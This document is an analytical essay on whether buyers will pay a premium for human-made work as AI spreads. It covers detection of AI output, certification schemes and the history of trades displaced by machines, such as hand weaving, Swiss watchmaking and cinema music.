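Suppose the carpenter can't sell a board for less than 50 dollars. The shopper will pay that much only if they believe that at least 71 percent of the labels are true. At 60 percent, the shopper will pay at most 46 dollars, and the carpenter loses the sale. If honest carpenters then give up, a larger share of the remaining labels is false, trust falls further and carpenters with lower costs start to leave too. This can continue until every board sells for 25 dollars. The shopper would still pay an extra 35 dollars for a handmade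 board, but no carpenter can convince the shopper that a board is handmade. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970 and called it a market for "lemons", meaning bad used cars.

Goldberg and Lam saw no such collapse in stock images, where total sales grew. But the marketplace checked for undisclosed AI, and all images cost the same, so a false label could not raise the price. Where human work sells for more, people can also earn the premium by faking it, so a premium that grows as AI spreads would attract more fraud.

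### How well people can tell

Buyers usually can't tell whether a work is human-made by looking closely. In the picture test used for *Beauty Is Human*, the median score was 60 percent, and guessing would give 50. The paper also reviews a survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most of whom were guessing when they tried to tell human from AI images, audio and text. In a study of faces, the people who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

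Music listeners did no better. When Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played people two AI songs and one human song in 2025, 97 percent couldn't tell which were which. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, about one person in eight would have passed by tossing a coin for each song, so the listeners may have been misled as well as uncertain.

People's mistakes also follow patterns that sellers could exploit. For example, people take mentions of family and the word "I" in an online profile as signs that a human wrote it, and an AI system can easily supply both.

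A more awkward problem is that people tend to assume a human made whatever they like. In the picture test in *Beauty Is Human*, people thought their own favorite was human-made 77 percent of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures 55 percent of the time.

Because participants chose a favorite after judging all the pictures, some may have picked from those they already thought were human-made. A reanalysis of an experiment with poems avoids this problem, because its 230 participants rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person wrote it, whether or not a person had. Participants also rated the AI poems higher on average.

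Without reliable labels, the most appealing work would get the benefit of seeming human, whoever made it. A good AI picture could sell at the premium for human work, while a student's clumsy drawing might look to buyers like a machine's mistake. Beginners would be hurt most, because their work is the least likely to impress anyone and they have no reputation for buyers to rely on.

### What certification can prove

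Makridis (2026) points out in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that if audiences value human-made work, reliable proof of origin has economic as well as cultural value. McGurk and Khachaturov, drawing on Darby and Karni, expect certifying organizations to emerge when sellers' claims go far beyond what buyers can check, the market is big enough to cover the fixed costs of certification, and buyers can coordinate. They think AI is creating all three conditions at once. The second condition is doubtful for small trades. An inspection that costs $1,000 a year adds 50 cents to each mug for a potter who sells 2,000 a year, but $50 to each table for a furniture maker who sells 20.

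The simplest certificates rely on the author's promise. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. An author declares that a person wrote the text, apart from minor uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar, and signs a license to use the mark. Readers can look the book up in a public register. The Guild owns the trademark and can act against misuse, but it doesn't watch authors write, so someone could falsely declare that a chatbot's draft was their own work. The mark probably works best for writers with a reputation to lose.

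Content Credentials record a file's history. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organizations developed the underlying standard, in which a camera or an editing program attaches a record of what it did and signs it cryptographically. If somebody alters the file or the record afterward, the signature no longer matches. But many websites remove these records when users upload a picture, and screenshots don't preserve them, so a missing record proves nothing about a file's origin. A valid record shows which device or program signed the file, but it doesn't prove that a person made the image, because a camera can validly sign a photograph of an AI image on a screen. Signing devices can also have flaws. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture that the camera had not authenticated.

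Software that detects AI work needs no cooperation from the maker, but it makes mistakes. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and on peak days they somewhat outnumber the human ones. If its software wrongly flagged 1 percent of 80,000 human tracks, 800 human songs a day would disappear from recommendations. Deezer says it can add detection for almost any generator if it has examples of the output, but new generators keep appearing. The software judges only the recording, so it can't tell whether a singer is performing words that a chatbot wrote.

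The European Union requires labels on AI output rather than on human work. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Companies that provide generators must add marks to their output that software can read, and people who publish deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of existing people, places or events, must disclose that they are fake. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies whose generators are already on the market another six months to add the marks.

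The law is mainly meant to prevent deception about the world, and it does little to help people shopping for human art. An AI painting of a dragon isn't a deepfake, so its seller doesn't have to add a visible label. Deepfakes in clearly artistic or fictional works need only a discreet disclosure. AI text needs a visible label only if it informs the public about matters of public interest, and even that text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Shoppers in Europe therefore can't assume that an unlabeled novel or print is human-made.

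Harris Tweed, an older craft name, shows how much a reliable certificate can require. Under a British law of 1993, cloth may carry the name only if it was handwoven by islanders at their homes in the Outer Hebrides, finished on the islands, and made from pure virgin wool dyed and spun there. Inspectors check the cloth and stamp it with the trademark, an orb. They can do this because the weavers live in a small area, the looms are large and the product is a physical object. A novelist's work leaves much less for an inspector to see. The law protects only the name, so a factory elsewhere can sell a similar tweed under another name.

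### Work by people and machines together

Harris Tweed is only partly handmade. Mills spin the yarn and finish the cloth by machine, and the law requires only the weaving to be done by hand. This compromise works because everyone knows which step has to be done by hand. Writers, musicians and illustrators who use AI have no such agreement, and most future work may be made partly by people and partly by machines.

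The sales records use different definitions of AI-made work. The stock marketplace required an AI label for any use of AI, so a photographer who used it to remove a lamppost went into the same category as someone who generated an image from a one-line request. Part of the measured decline in human-made images could therefore reflect photographers adopting AI editing tools. Pixiv's figures may err in the opposite direction, because Kim and colleagues couldn't identify artists who used AI for a first sketch and drew the rest. Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks.

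The public also disagrees about how much AI use is acceptable in music. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 80 percent of people wanted labels on both AI-assisted and fully AI-generated music. But 45 percent found it acceptable for a favorite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, and 54 percent found it unacceptable for the artist to make a whole track with little human involvement. A single "contains AI" label wouldn't distinguish between these two uses.

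Such a label could also push artists toward more AI. McGurk and Khachaturov cite experiments by Mandel and Imas in which even minimal AI involvement greatly reduced what people would pay for art, as if it had contaminated the whole work. A hypothetical print might sell for $60 if a person did everything, $35 if the artist admitted to using AI for the background, and $25 if AI did it all. Using AI for the background costs the artist $25, but using it for the rest costs only another $10. Artists who have admitted to the first use therefore have little reason to keep drawing by hand. The initial $25 loss also gives artists a strong reason not to disclose small uses of AI.

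McGurk and Khachaturov propose asking instead whether the customer is paying for the human contribution, which they call "constitutive human presence". A therapist who uses AI to file notes would pass, because the client is paying for the therapist's attention in the session, but one who reads out a chatbot's replies would fail. This is a sensible test for a single purchase, but it depends on each buyer's reasons. One fan may care only that the singer is human, while another may want to know who wrote the lyrics. A certificate would have to state what the person did, such as "lyrics and vocals by a human", and somebody would have to check it.

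Checking that work is human-made could also burden workers. The surest way to prove that a person wrote a report is to record every keystroke, and McGurk and Khachaturov worry about surveillance. They want systems that protect workers' privacy and let them keep their credentials when they change employers.

For professional work, the usual proof of human involvement is a signature, which identifies who will answer for mistakes but not who did the thinking. McGurk and Khachaturov call the resulting risk "liability laundering". A client can sue a lawyer who signs a faulty contract drafted by AI, even if that lawyer could not have written the contract or found the error in it.

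## What happened to hand skills after earlier mechanization

The sales records for images, 3D models and music cover a few years at most, but a skill can take a working lifetime to disappear, so this section looks at older trades. Cotton weavers, Swiss watchmakers and cinema musicians all lost most of their jobs after a new machine arrived, and vinyl records nearly vanished from American shops. The table shows how far each declined, what remains and who still pays for it.

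| Trade | At its height | After the fall | Latest figure | Who pays for the old way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton hand weavers, Britain | 240,000 (1820) | 10,000 (1860) | No trade left to count | Hobbyists, who weave for themselves |
| Swiss watch workers | Nearly 90,000 (1970) | 30,000 (1988) | 64,807 (2025) | Wealthy buyers, mostly abroad |
| Cinema musicians, Washington, D.C. | About 200 (late 1920s) | About 75 (1931) | No good count | Audiences at special screenings |
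| Vinyl albums, United States | 344 million (1977) | 0.9 million (2006) | 41 million (2022) | Fans and collectors |

The last row counts records and not workers, so it is evidence about demand only.

### Cotton weavers

Machines at first created work for hand weavers. Spinning mills began producing cheap yarn in the 1780s, and no machine could yet weave it well, so people wove it by hand. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of people weaving cotton by hand in Britain rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then factories installed power looms in large numbers. The number of hand weavers was still 227,000 in 1832, but it fell to 60,000 by 1845 and 10,000 by 1860.

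Weavers' pay collapsed long before their employment did. From 1793 to 1817, they earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its earlier ratio to building laborers' wages. Their earnings collapsed in the 1820s, but few of them left the trade in that decade. In 1832 the number of weavers was still 95 percent of its peak, so someone looking only at employment might have thought the trade was coping. By the middle of the century, building laborers earned three to four times as much as weavers.

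The counts are rough. For 1780 and 1792, Allen estimated how much yarn hand weavers used and divided it by an assumed amount per weaver, which for 1792 was 300 pounds a year. But his figures for working speed imply that a good full-time weaver used about 490 pounds a year making medium-grade cloth, and over 1,300 making coarse calico. The figures from 1806 onward come from a 1910 study and agree well with estimates made by the same method. So the peak of 240,000 may include many part-time weavers, and considerably fewer people may have made a full living from weaving.

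No group of buyers kept cotton handweaving going as a trade by paying more for the cloth. Allen writes that hand looms eventually became "play things for the artsy-craftsy middle class", but hobbyists who weave for themselves don't need to hire weavers. Harris Tweed weavers still sell handwoven wool cloth, and a law protects its name. Handwoven cotton had no such protection, and nobody could tell from across a room whether a shirt was handwoven.

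Hand weavers' high wages also hastened their replacement by machines. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1802. It averaged 35 picks a minute (a pick is one pass of the shuttle across the cloth), while a good hand weaver averaged 65. According to Allen's model of costs, the loom could still undercut hand weavers because their wages were so high. It needed only 33 picks a minute to compete if the mill also had a machine to prepare the yarn. Around 1770, when weavers earned just 70 percent of a building laborer's wage, a power loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute, a speed inventors didn't reach until around 1820.

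Manufacturers paid weavers extra because weavers were scarce, and such a premium gives inventors a reason to build a substitute. A premium for work done by people is safer, since a faster loom can't produce handmade cloth. Much of what lawyers and radiologists earn today probably reflects their scarcity.

Hand weaving lasted longer in Ulster, but only because labor was cheap. Power looms needed just minor changes to weave linen, yet Irish weavers still made it by hand in the 1840s, when power looms had already driven most of Britain's cotton handloom weavers out of business. Then famine and emigration reduced the number of workers, wages rose, and manufacturers brought in power looms during the 1850s. A hand trade may survive because its workers accept lower pay, so its survival doesn't prove that customers will pay more for handwork.

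### Swiss watchmakers

A mechanical watch runs on a spring and gears. A quartz watch, first sold in 1969, runs on a battery and keeps time by the vibration of a crystal. It is more accurate and has far fewer parts. The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Watch industry workforce reaches record high* reports that the number of Swiss watch workers fell from nearly 90,000 to 30,000 between 1970 and 1988. Quartz was not the only cause. Europa Star's *Debunking the Quartz Crisis* quotes a 1977 editorial that pointed to the economic crisis of the time.

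Employment then recovered, slowly at first. JCK's *Swiss Watch Work Force at 25-Year High* gives 41,728 workers for September 2005, and *Boom in watchmaking industry employment* (2023), from the Swiss government's SME portal, gives 60,823 for September 2022. Swissinfo's *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid* gives 64,807 for September 2025, down 835 from a year earlier and equal to 72 percent of the 1970 level. The figures for the years in between don't quite agree. An article from about 2001 describes the workforce as steady at around 34,000 for fifteen years, while the industry's own 2005 census report describes it as fluctuating around 40,000, perhaps because the two counts covered different firms.

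According to *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013), Switzerland had 55 percent of the world's watch exports by value before quartz, about 30 percent a decade later, and 55 percent again in 2008. The 2008 share is the least reliable of the three, because an official at the Swiss watch federation told Raffaelli that complete global figures stop in 1995. Switzerland's figures for its own industry are more reliable. In 2008, mechanical watches were 16.5 percent of the watches it produced but more than 70 percent of their value. The average export price was $2,612 for a mechanical watch and $211 for a quartz watch.

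This market is tiny in units. Switzerland made about 4.3 million mechanical watches in 2008, or about one in 280 of the roughly 1.2 billion watches made worldwide. The trade has since moved further toward fewer, more expensive watches. According to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025*, the country exported 14.6 million watches that year, 44 percent fewer than it made in 2008. They were worth 24.4 billion francs, or about 1,670 francs each before retail markup.

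Watch companies worked hard to create this demand. Raffaelli coded 700 Swiss advertisements published in trade journals between 1970 and 2008. In the years up to 1982, 44 percent mentioned a mechanical movement. That share fell to 8 percent in 1984 and reached 78 percent in 2006. The share that mentioned the company's founding rose from 5 percent before 1983 to 28 percent after 1990. The companies could no longer compete on accuracy, so they sold heritage and status. Advertisements show only what companies claimed, and customers may have had other reasons to buy. Still, paying twelve times as much for a watch that keeps worse time is consistent with Veblen's theory that people buy expensive goods to display status.

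It is less clear how much of the price is a premium for human work. Machines cut most of the parts in most mechanical watches, and customers may be paying for the brand, the gold or the charm of the mechanism. No experiments separate these from the watchmaker's labor. Similarly, most of the 64,807 workers could probably not build a watch. Administrative staff made up about a quarter of the workforce in 2022, and Insight Luxury's *Swiss watch industry records first decline in employment* (2025) reports that a quarter of the 2025 workforce had no formal training.

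The revival also owed a lot to quartz watches. In 1983 a Swiss company launched the Swatch, a plastic quartz watch that cost 80 percent less to produce than a typical mechanical one. It sold in huge numbers as a fashion accessory and gave the industry the money and confidence to invest in mechanical watches again. Hand weaving got no such investment, because the profits from power looms went to mill owners, who had no reason to spend them on hand looms.

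Most buyers of this work now live outside Switzerland. The United States took 17 percent of exports in 2025. Exports to China fell by over a third in two years, and total exports and employment both declined in 2025. The industry's performance depends largely on watches with an export price above 3,000 francs. A trade that depends on wealthy foreigners can lose jobs because of a tariff or a property slump abroad, however skilled its workers are.

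### The years without apprentices

Swiss watchmaking nearly stopped training people while demand was low. Times Higher Education's *Watchmaking industry* (1995) reports that traditional schools in Switzerland closed when quartz watches became popular. Swissinfo's *Resurgent watchmakers in need of new blood* reports that the school in La Chaux-de-Fonds, in the heart of the watchmaking region, stayed open but took only two or three students a year around 1991. Parents told their sons to do anything but watchmaking. In about 1993, the employers' association found that a third of the industry's workers were 55 or older and would retire within ten years.

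When buyers returned, companies could not find enough watchmakers. Wages rose by 8 percent in two years, Geneva firms hired from France, and the luxury brand Chopard set up its own training scheme. By about 2001 the school in La Chaux-de-Fonds was taking 15 to 18 students a year.

Nobody seems to have known how large the shortage was. In 1995 the Swiss industry estimated that the world was short of more than 26,000 traditional watchmakers. In 2001 Switzerland's six watchmaking schools produced about 125 graduates a year, of whom as many as 50 went into other work. At 75 a year, the schools would have needed almost 350 years to fill a gap of 26,000. The secretary-general of the employers' association thought 125 graduates a year was enough, while the watchmaker Franck Muller said the industry needed thousands more. The figure of 26,000 looks exaggerated, and employers who want more applicants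 to choose from have a reason to exaggerate a shortage.

Watchmaking skills survived because the gap in demand lasted only fifteen or twenty years. A watchmaker who qualified at 20 in 1970 was 45 in 1995 and could still teach for two decades. If demand had not returned until 2020, the same watchmaker would have been 70. The gap was also shortest in the most skilled part of the trade. Europa Star notes that makers of fine mechanical watches such as Blancpain and Jaeger-LeCoultre were already growing again in 1983, the industry's worst year.

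### Cinema musicians

Silent films had live music, from a lone organist to an orchestra of a hundred. Papers Past's *Synthetic Music*, a newspaper report from 1928, says that the American Federation of Musicians had 158,000 members, many of them in cinema orchestras. *The Jazz Singer*, which made synchronized sound popular, had come out in 1927. By November 1928, Variety (1928) listed 19 Loew theaters in and around New York that had dropped their musicians and organists.

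The best figures come from the United States Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), which found that sound film had displaced more than half of the country's theater musicians. The bureau looked closely at Washington, D.C., because the Depression was thought to have hurt it less than any other city of its size and because all of its cinemas had converted to sound. White theaters there had lost 108 musicians, or 60 percent, and theaters for Black audiences had lost 21, or 91 percent. These figures imply that about 200 musicians had worked in the city's cinemas and about 75 still did. The musicians were well paid, earning $75 to $90 for a 42-hour week, while a doorman earned about $20.

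Sound film helped projectionists. Washington had about as many of them as before, and they gained bargaining power because no show could go on without them. *Labor Troubles* describes a dispute in Minneapolis that ended with a theater paying its projectionists $150 a week each and adding a second one to every shift.

Estimates for larger areas are much less reliable. In 1929 the president of the musicians' union told Time, in *Weber v. Robots*, that 10,000 musicians were jobless. Less than a year later, Papers Past's *Talkie Victims* (1930) reported that most of 140,000 American and Canadian musicians had lost their work. The Depression had begun by then, but it can hardly explain all of the difference. In Britain, the minister of labour told Parliament that 4,478 musicians were registered as wholly unemployed in June 1931, but that she had no information on how many had lost their jobs to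 talking films (Hansard, 1931).

The union responded by asking the public to insist on human players. It placed advertisements in some 600 newspapers. One showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept. The campaign began in 1930 and cost over $500,000, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, a history by the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, reports that by the summer of 1936 the campaign had failed and audiences had embraced sound films.

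This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that loyalty to human workers will protect them, but it isn't a clean test. Audiences couldn't choose between the same talking picture with and without an orchestra. They had to give up the orchestra to get films with dialogue. They also didn't have to accept music that no one had played. In 1930 about 400 musicians in New York and Hollywood studios recorded the music that cinemas and record buyers across the country heard, and those recordings replaced many thousands of players.

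The 1930 report also warned that symphony orchestras in the larger American cities faced extinction, but that did not happen. Musicians could still find work in concert halls, dance bands and schools, so people kept learning the violin after cinemas stopped hiring violinists. Orchestras now sometimes play along to films in concert halls, and a few old cinemas still have an organist, but this niche has not brought back the neighborhood cinema as an employer of musicians. A skill can survive the loss of one kind of customer if it has others, which cotton weaving did not.

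### Vinyl records

Raffaelli mentions vinyl records, fountain pens and streetcars as old technologies that have come back. The Recording Industry Association of America counted 344 million vinyl albums shipped in 1977 and fewer than a million in 2006. In 2022, when vinyl outsold CDs, shipments were 41 million, about an eighth of the old peak. Vinyl had lost its market to cassettes and CDs well before streaming, and most of its recovery came after streaming had made recorded music almost free. Some listeners apparently wanted a physical copy once they no longer needed one to hear the music.

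Vinyl records are made in factories, so their revival is evidence that people will pay for an obsolete format, not for handwork. The revival supports few skilled jobs, mainly in cutting master discs and maintaining presses. It also shows that a revived trade can be fragile. In February 2020 a fire in California destroyed one of the only two factories in the world that made the lacquer-coated discs engineers use to cut most masters. If the other factory had closed years earlier, fans' willingness to pay would not have helped much.

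### Why watchmaking came back

Of these trades, only watchmaking clearly collapsed, stopped training people, and then returned as a small luxury business that relied on the last masters and the last machines. Vinyl's revival also relied on the last machines, but otherwise fits this pattern less well. Cotton weaving collapsed and never came back as a trade, and cinema musicians lost their jobs but kept their skill.

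Watchmakers had several advantages over weavers. A watch is visible on the wrist, lasts for decades and carries the maker's name, so it displays wealth well. Master watchmakers were still alive when buyers returned. The industry also had schools it could reopen and income from cheap quartz watches. Any of these might have been decisive, but we can't tell which from a single successful case.

Even watchmaking does not quite match the pattern. It isn't small, with almost 65,000 workers, and its best workshops never went long without customers. Mechanical watchmaking recovered after 1983, but the skill did not have to come back from nothing, because about 30,000 people still worked in the industry at its lowest point.

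### The trades that left no niche

These cases also make revival look more common than it is because of *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions from survivors while ignoring those that didn't survive. Suppose machines take over twenty trades, and two later return as luxury crafts. Journalists, business professors and the workshops' owners all write about those two. Someone who read only their work would think that mechanized trades usually recover, although the true rate is one in ten. Raffaelli wanted to know how old technologies come back, so he sensibly chose one that had. His study can help explain a revival, but it can't show how likely one is.

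Telephone operators once connected every call by hand. The dial system then let callers make their own connections, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) published a special article on the dial telephone and unemployment. A niche market for hand-connected calls does not seem to have formed. Operating a switchboard took practice and some tact, but callers had little interest in who connected them.

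Hand spinning shows how poor the records of a vanished trade can be. Allen writes that it employed most of the women in Britain by 1770, before mills made yarn so cheap that women stopped spinning by hand. Yet in *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider say that the first long-run wage series for the trade was the one they built for an earlier paper. Allen and the pair still disagree about what spinners earned. He thinks they gave too much weight to part-time and low-quality workers, and they dispute his claim that spinners were well paid. If historians can't agree on the pay in one of the country's largest occupations, they probably don't know much about smaller trades that disappeared.

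The bias can also favor failures. Hand weavers are famous because their ruin was dramatic, and a trade that shrinks gradually as its members retire may attract less attention than one that collapses or revives. The four trades in the table are therefore not a representative sample, and their success rate of one or two in four is not a sound basis for predicting what will happen to illustrators or translators.

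### Were buyers just too poor?

Imas expects people to spend more on goods with a human element as they get richer. That would be consistent with hand trades having declined only because most buyers couldn't afford handmade goods. Watchmaking offers some support for this, since the buyers who revived it included newly rich people in Asia and Eastern Europe, and most of the money comes from expensive watches.

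But poverty can't be the only reason that hand trades declined. People who switched to quartz in the 1970s had been able to afford mechanical watches a few years earlier. They switched because quartz was cheaper and better. New York cinemas dismissed their orchestras in 1928, during a boom. Americans have become several times richer since then, but ordinary cinemas have not brought orchestras back. In Ulster, hand weaving began to decline when weavers' wages rose, not because customers had become poorer. Someone who blames poverty alone could reply that incomes are still too low, but that claim can't be tested unless they say how high incomes would have to be.

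The cinema fits Trammell's opposing view that new products keep drawing spending away from human performers. Sound films had spoken dialogue, which even the best orchestra could not add to a silent film. In his Forethought essay, Trammell points out that people spend much more in total on movies than on live theater, even though a theater ticket often costs more.

Watchmaking is the best counterexample. If Raffaelli's figures are right, Swiss watchmakers lost almost half of their share of world exports and then regained it all, mostly with an obsolete technology, so rising wealth can sometimes restore an old trade's place in its own market. However, Trammell's claim is about human work's share of all spending, which a recovery in one luxury product hardly affects. It also isn't clear that watch buyers are paying for human work.

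Neither view considers whether anyone still had the skills. Rich buyers were able to bring back mechanical watches partly because people who could make them were still working. The wealthy of 1900 could have afforded any amount of handwoven cotton, but most of the weavers who had learned the trade before the power loom had died by then.

### Where AI may differ

McGurk and Khachaturov argue that AI may differ from these earlier machines because it competes in art as well as in functional goods. People value a painting or a song partly for who made it, whereas they value calico for its use, so an abundance of machine-made songs might make human ones more valuable.

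The case of the cinema musicians counts somewhat against this argument, because they worked in an art and audiences still accepted their replacement by sound film. But the studio players who replaced them were also human, so audiences were giving up live performance, not human authorship. None of these trades faced a machine that could compose. Chess players have kept their audience even though computers beat them, but contests are a special case because spectators come to see who wins.

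AI also competes in expert judgment, which makes the earlier cases less reassuring than they look. Society could do without hand weavers because almost anyone could judge the cloth. A merchant could see a flaw, and mill overseers needed to understand power looms, not hand looms. Anyone can check a quartz watch against another clock. But patients can't check a diagnosis this way, and clients can't check a contract. If the people who could have written the contract disappear, clients may not notice a problem until a dispute reaches court.

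AI could also spread more like sound film than like the power loom, because it reaches most offices through computers they already own. Britain took almost fifty years to go from 2,400 power looms to 400,000, because somebody had to build each one and put it in a mill. Many handloom weavers could therefore keep weaving for the rest of their working lives, although for miserable pay. Cinemas needed only one new sound system each, and most of Washington's cinema musicians were gone within four years.

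A fast collapse matters most for training. Swiss watchmaking could go fifteen or twenty years with hardly any apprentices because its customers could wait for new mechanical watches without coming to harm. If a hospital stopped training radiologists and then found that it needed people to overrule its AI system, it would have to treat patients for years before the first new class was ready.

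## How many practitioners surviving crafts support and train

Most surviving crafts employ far fewer people than Swiss watchmaking did at its lowest point. Whether a craft can keep its skills alive depends on how many people its sales support and how many of them teach, but sales records don't include either number.

### From sales to makers and learners

The number of practitioners that a craft can support is roughly

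revenue × makers' share ÷ living income.

The makers' share is what remains after shops, wholesalers and suppliers have taken their part. To stay the same size, the craft needs this many beginners each year:

practitioners ÷ length of career ÷ fraction of beginners who finish.

A hypothetical craft with £50 million in annual sales, half of which goes to makers, could support about 830 makers if each needs £30,000 a year. If careers last 30 years, about 28 makers leave each year, so 28 beginners have to start each year to replace them, or 56 if half drop out.

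The share of the price that makers keep can matter as much as sales. The Japanese economy ministry's briefing *第15回エンタメ・クリエイティブ政策研究会【伝統的工芸品】* (2026) describes a porcelain maker in Arita whose wholesale price was only about 25 percent of the list price until it began selling directly to customers. If makers in the invented craft kept 25 percent instead of 50, the same £50 million would support about 415 of them.

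Beginners also need money to live on before they can sell anything. Suppose a learner's wages and materials, plus the teacher's lost time, cost £20,000 a year more than the learner's work brings in, and that training takes three years. If half of all beginners drop out, on average halfway through, each new maker costs £60,000 to train, plus £30,000 spent on a beginner who left. Spread over a 30-year career, that is £3,000 a year. Each practitioner then requires £33,000 a year instead of £30,000, and the craft supports about 760 makers instead of 830.

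So training takes up less than a tenth of this craft's makers, which the craft can probably sustain. But a maker who takes on an apprentice gives up £20,000 of a £30,000 annual income.

The calculation also assumes that makers earn about the same, which they rarely do. In Nagano Prefecture's survey of its traditional craft businesses for fiscal 2023 (*長野県伝統的工芸品産業実態調査結果について*), the businesses that answered had 863 workers and sales of ¥9.52 billion, or about ¥11 million per worker. But about a third of them sold less than ¥5 million that year, while 13 percent sold over ¥100 million. A craft with high average sales per worker may not support everyone in it if a few large workshops make most of the sales.

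### What the British counts show

The charity Heritage Crafts publishes a Red List of crafts at risk in Britain. Its *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* describes the 2025 edition, which covers 285 crafts. The list classes 72 as "critically endangered", meaning they are at serious risk of dying out in Britain, and 93 as "endangered", meaning they still have enough makers to pass on the skill but face serious doubts about their future. Another 115 are viable, and the remaining five have already died out in Britain.

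The number of crafts at risk rose from 146 in 2023 to 165 in 2025. But according to IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025), 17 of the crafts in the two at-risk categories were new entries, so most of the increase may reflect wider coverage. No craft died out between the two editions, and a few, such as hazel basket making, are recovering.

Crafts with fewer than five practitioners are usually critically endangered and those with over a hundred are usually viable, according to the first edition of *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* (Bertram, 2017). These figures are only a rough guide, because Heritage Crafts doesn't define its categories by a fixed number of makers. If a career lasts 30 years, a craft with a hundred makers needs only three or four people to qualify each year to stay that size. South West Londoner's *Watchmaking is ‘critically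 endangered’, report says* reports that Britain had fewer than 20 professional watchmakers in 2023, and even fewer apprentices. A trade of 20 needs one new maker every eighteen months, so a handful of apprentices could be enough to maintain it. It would still be fragile, since two or three early retirements could remove much of the trade's knowledge.

Traditional boat building, by contrast, seems to have far more beginners than full-time jobs for them. Marine Industry News' *Boatbuilding added to ‘endangered’ list of British crafts* describes a 2023 survey that found 21 to 50 full-time builders, 50 to 100 people who built boats alongside other work, and more than 50 trainees. Even 50 full-time builders would need fewer than two replacements a year, but about 25 trainees finish annually if they take two years to qualify. Some presumably go on to modern boatyards, but more training would not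 create full-time jobs in the traditional craft.

These cases help explain why the reasons people give for decline seem to conflict. Some crafts, such as fan making, may lack customers, while others, such as stonemasonry, may lack workers. Makers told Bertram that many customers would not pay more for handmade British goods, and that some couldn't tell a maker from a firm that only finishes or assembles a product. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Thursday 12th June 2025* (2025), the chair of English Heritage said that demand for stonemasons, thatchers and other building craftspeople "greatly outstrips" supply.

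The best-known figures for the whole sector are old. Culture Derbyshire (2013) reports a study that counted 209,390 people in 83,490 firms, with a turnover of £10.8 billion. After paying for materials and other supplies, the firms had £4.4 billion left, or about £21,000 per person, to cover wages, profits and any training. More of these people were over 60 than under 25. Lord Freyberg still used the study's figures when he opened the 2025 debate, and asked the government to collect new ones.

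### Japan and India

Japan's records go back further. The government designates certain crafts as traditional, such as Wajima lacquerware. To qualify, a craft normally needs at least 10 enterprises or 30 people in its area, according to METI's *Japan’s Nationally Designated Traditional Craft Products*. The figures below for fiscal 1998 and 2022 come from the METI briefing, and the earlier ones from Japan Economic Foundation's *What Craftwork Industries Look Like Now*. The last column shows output per worker.

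| Period | Workers | Output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (workers in 1979, output in 1983) | 290,000 | ¥540.6 billion | ¥1.9 million |
| Fiscal 1998 | 115,000 | ¥278.4 billion | ¥2.4 million |
| 2005 | 90,000 | ¥180 billion | ¥2.0 million |
| Fiscal 2022 | 48,000 | ¥105 billion | ¥2.2 million |

The figures are not fully consistent. METI's briefing also says output has been below ¥100 billion since fiscal 2016, and the ministry changed how it collects output data in 2018. Still, the number of workers has clearly fallen by more than 80 percent, even though the government kept adding crafts to the list, which now has 244.

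Output per worker has hardly changed, because the number of workers fell roughly in step with sales. Those who stayed did not become better off. Each worker's yearly output of ¥2.2 million is about half the average Japanese salary, and makers have to buy materials out of it. Many of them must be part-timers, pensioners or people with another income in the family. Japan for Sustainability, an environmental group, estimated that a craft worker needs to produce about ¥10 million a year to live comfortably. By that standard, output in fiscal 2022 would support about 10,500 of the 48,000 workers.

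The workers are also old. In fiscal 2022, 64 percent were 50 or over, 18 percent were 70 or over and only 6 percent, about 2,900 people, were under 30. If those under 30 joined over the previous ten years, fewer than 300 entered each year. With 40-year careers, that rate can sustain a workforce of only about 12,000, though people who start later in life would raise the figure. METI warns that the workforce could halve within ten years.

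Yet foreign interest in these crafts is growing. The Japan Times (2025) reports strong worldwide demand and raises the question of whether there will be enough artisans to meet it. At a Tokyo showroom for traditional crafts, foreigners bought about half of the items sold in 2024 and spent twice as much per visitor as Japanese customers. Some artisans who could have used this money to train someone may retire before it reaches them.

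India's handloom trade has far more workers than any surviving hand trade in another country. The fourth national handloom census, in 2019–20, counted 3.5 million workers, down from 4.3 million ten years earlier and about 6.5 million in the mid-1990s. But around two-thirds of weaver households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, then about $70, even though a 1985 law reserves certain kinds of cloth for handlooms. As in nineteenth-century Ulster, handwork can survive on low pay, but parents who earn so little have good reason to want a different job for their children.

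### Why a maker with a full order book may train nobody

Robin Wood, who turns wooden bowls on a foot-powered lathe in England, told the BBC in about 2010 that an apprentice would be "a serious liability" to his business in the first year and would start to hold their own in the second. By the third year they would be useful to him, but would probably leave to set up on their own.

In any trade, an employer who pays for general training may never earn the money back, because the trainee can take the skill to a competitor, as the economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s. Apprentices used to cover the cost by paying a fee, or by working for low wages for up to seven years under a contract that stopped them from leaving. Nick Wright, who ran a Sheffield firm that made scissors by hand, suggested in the same BBC article that learners should go back to paying for their training, as university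 students do. He had three skilled workers, all in their mid-sixties, and couldn't afford both their wages and a trainee's.

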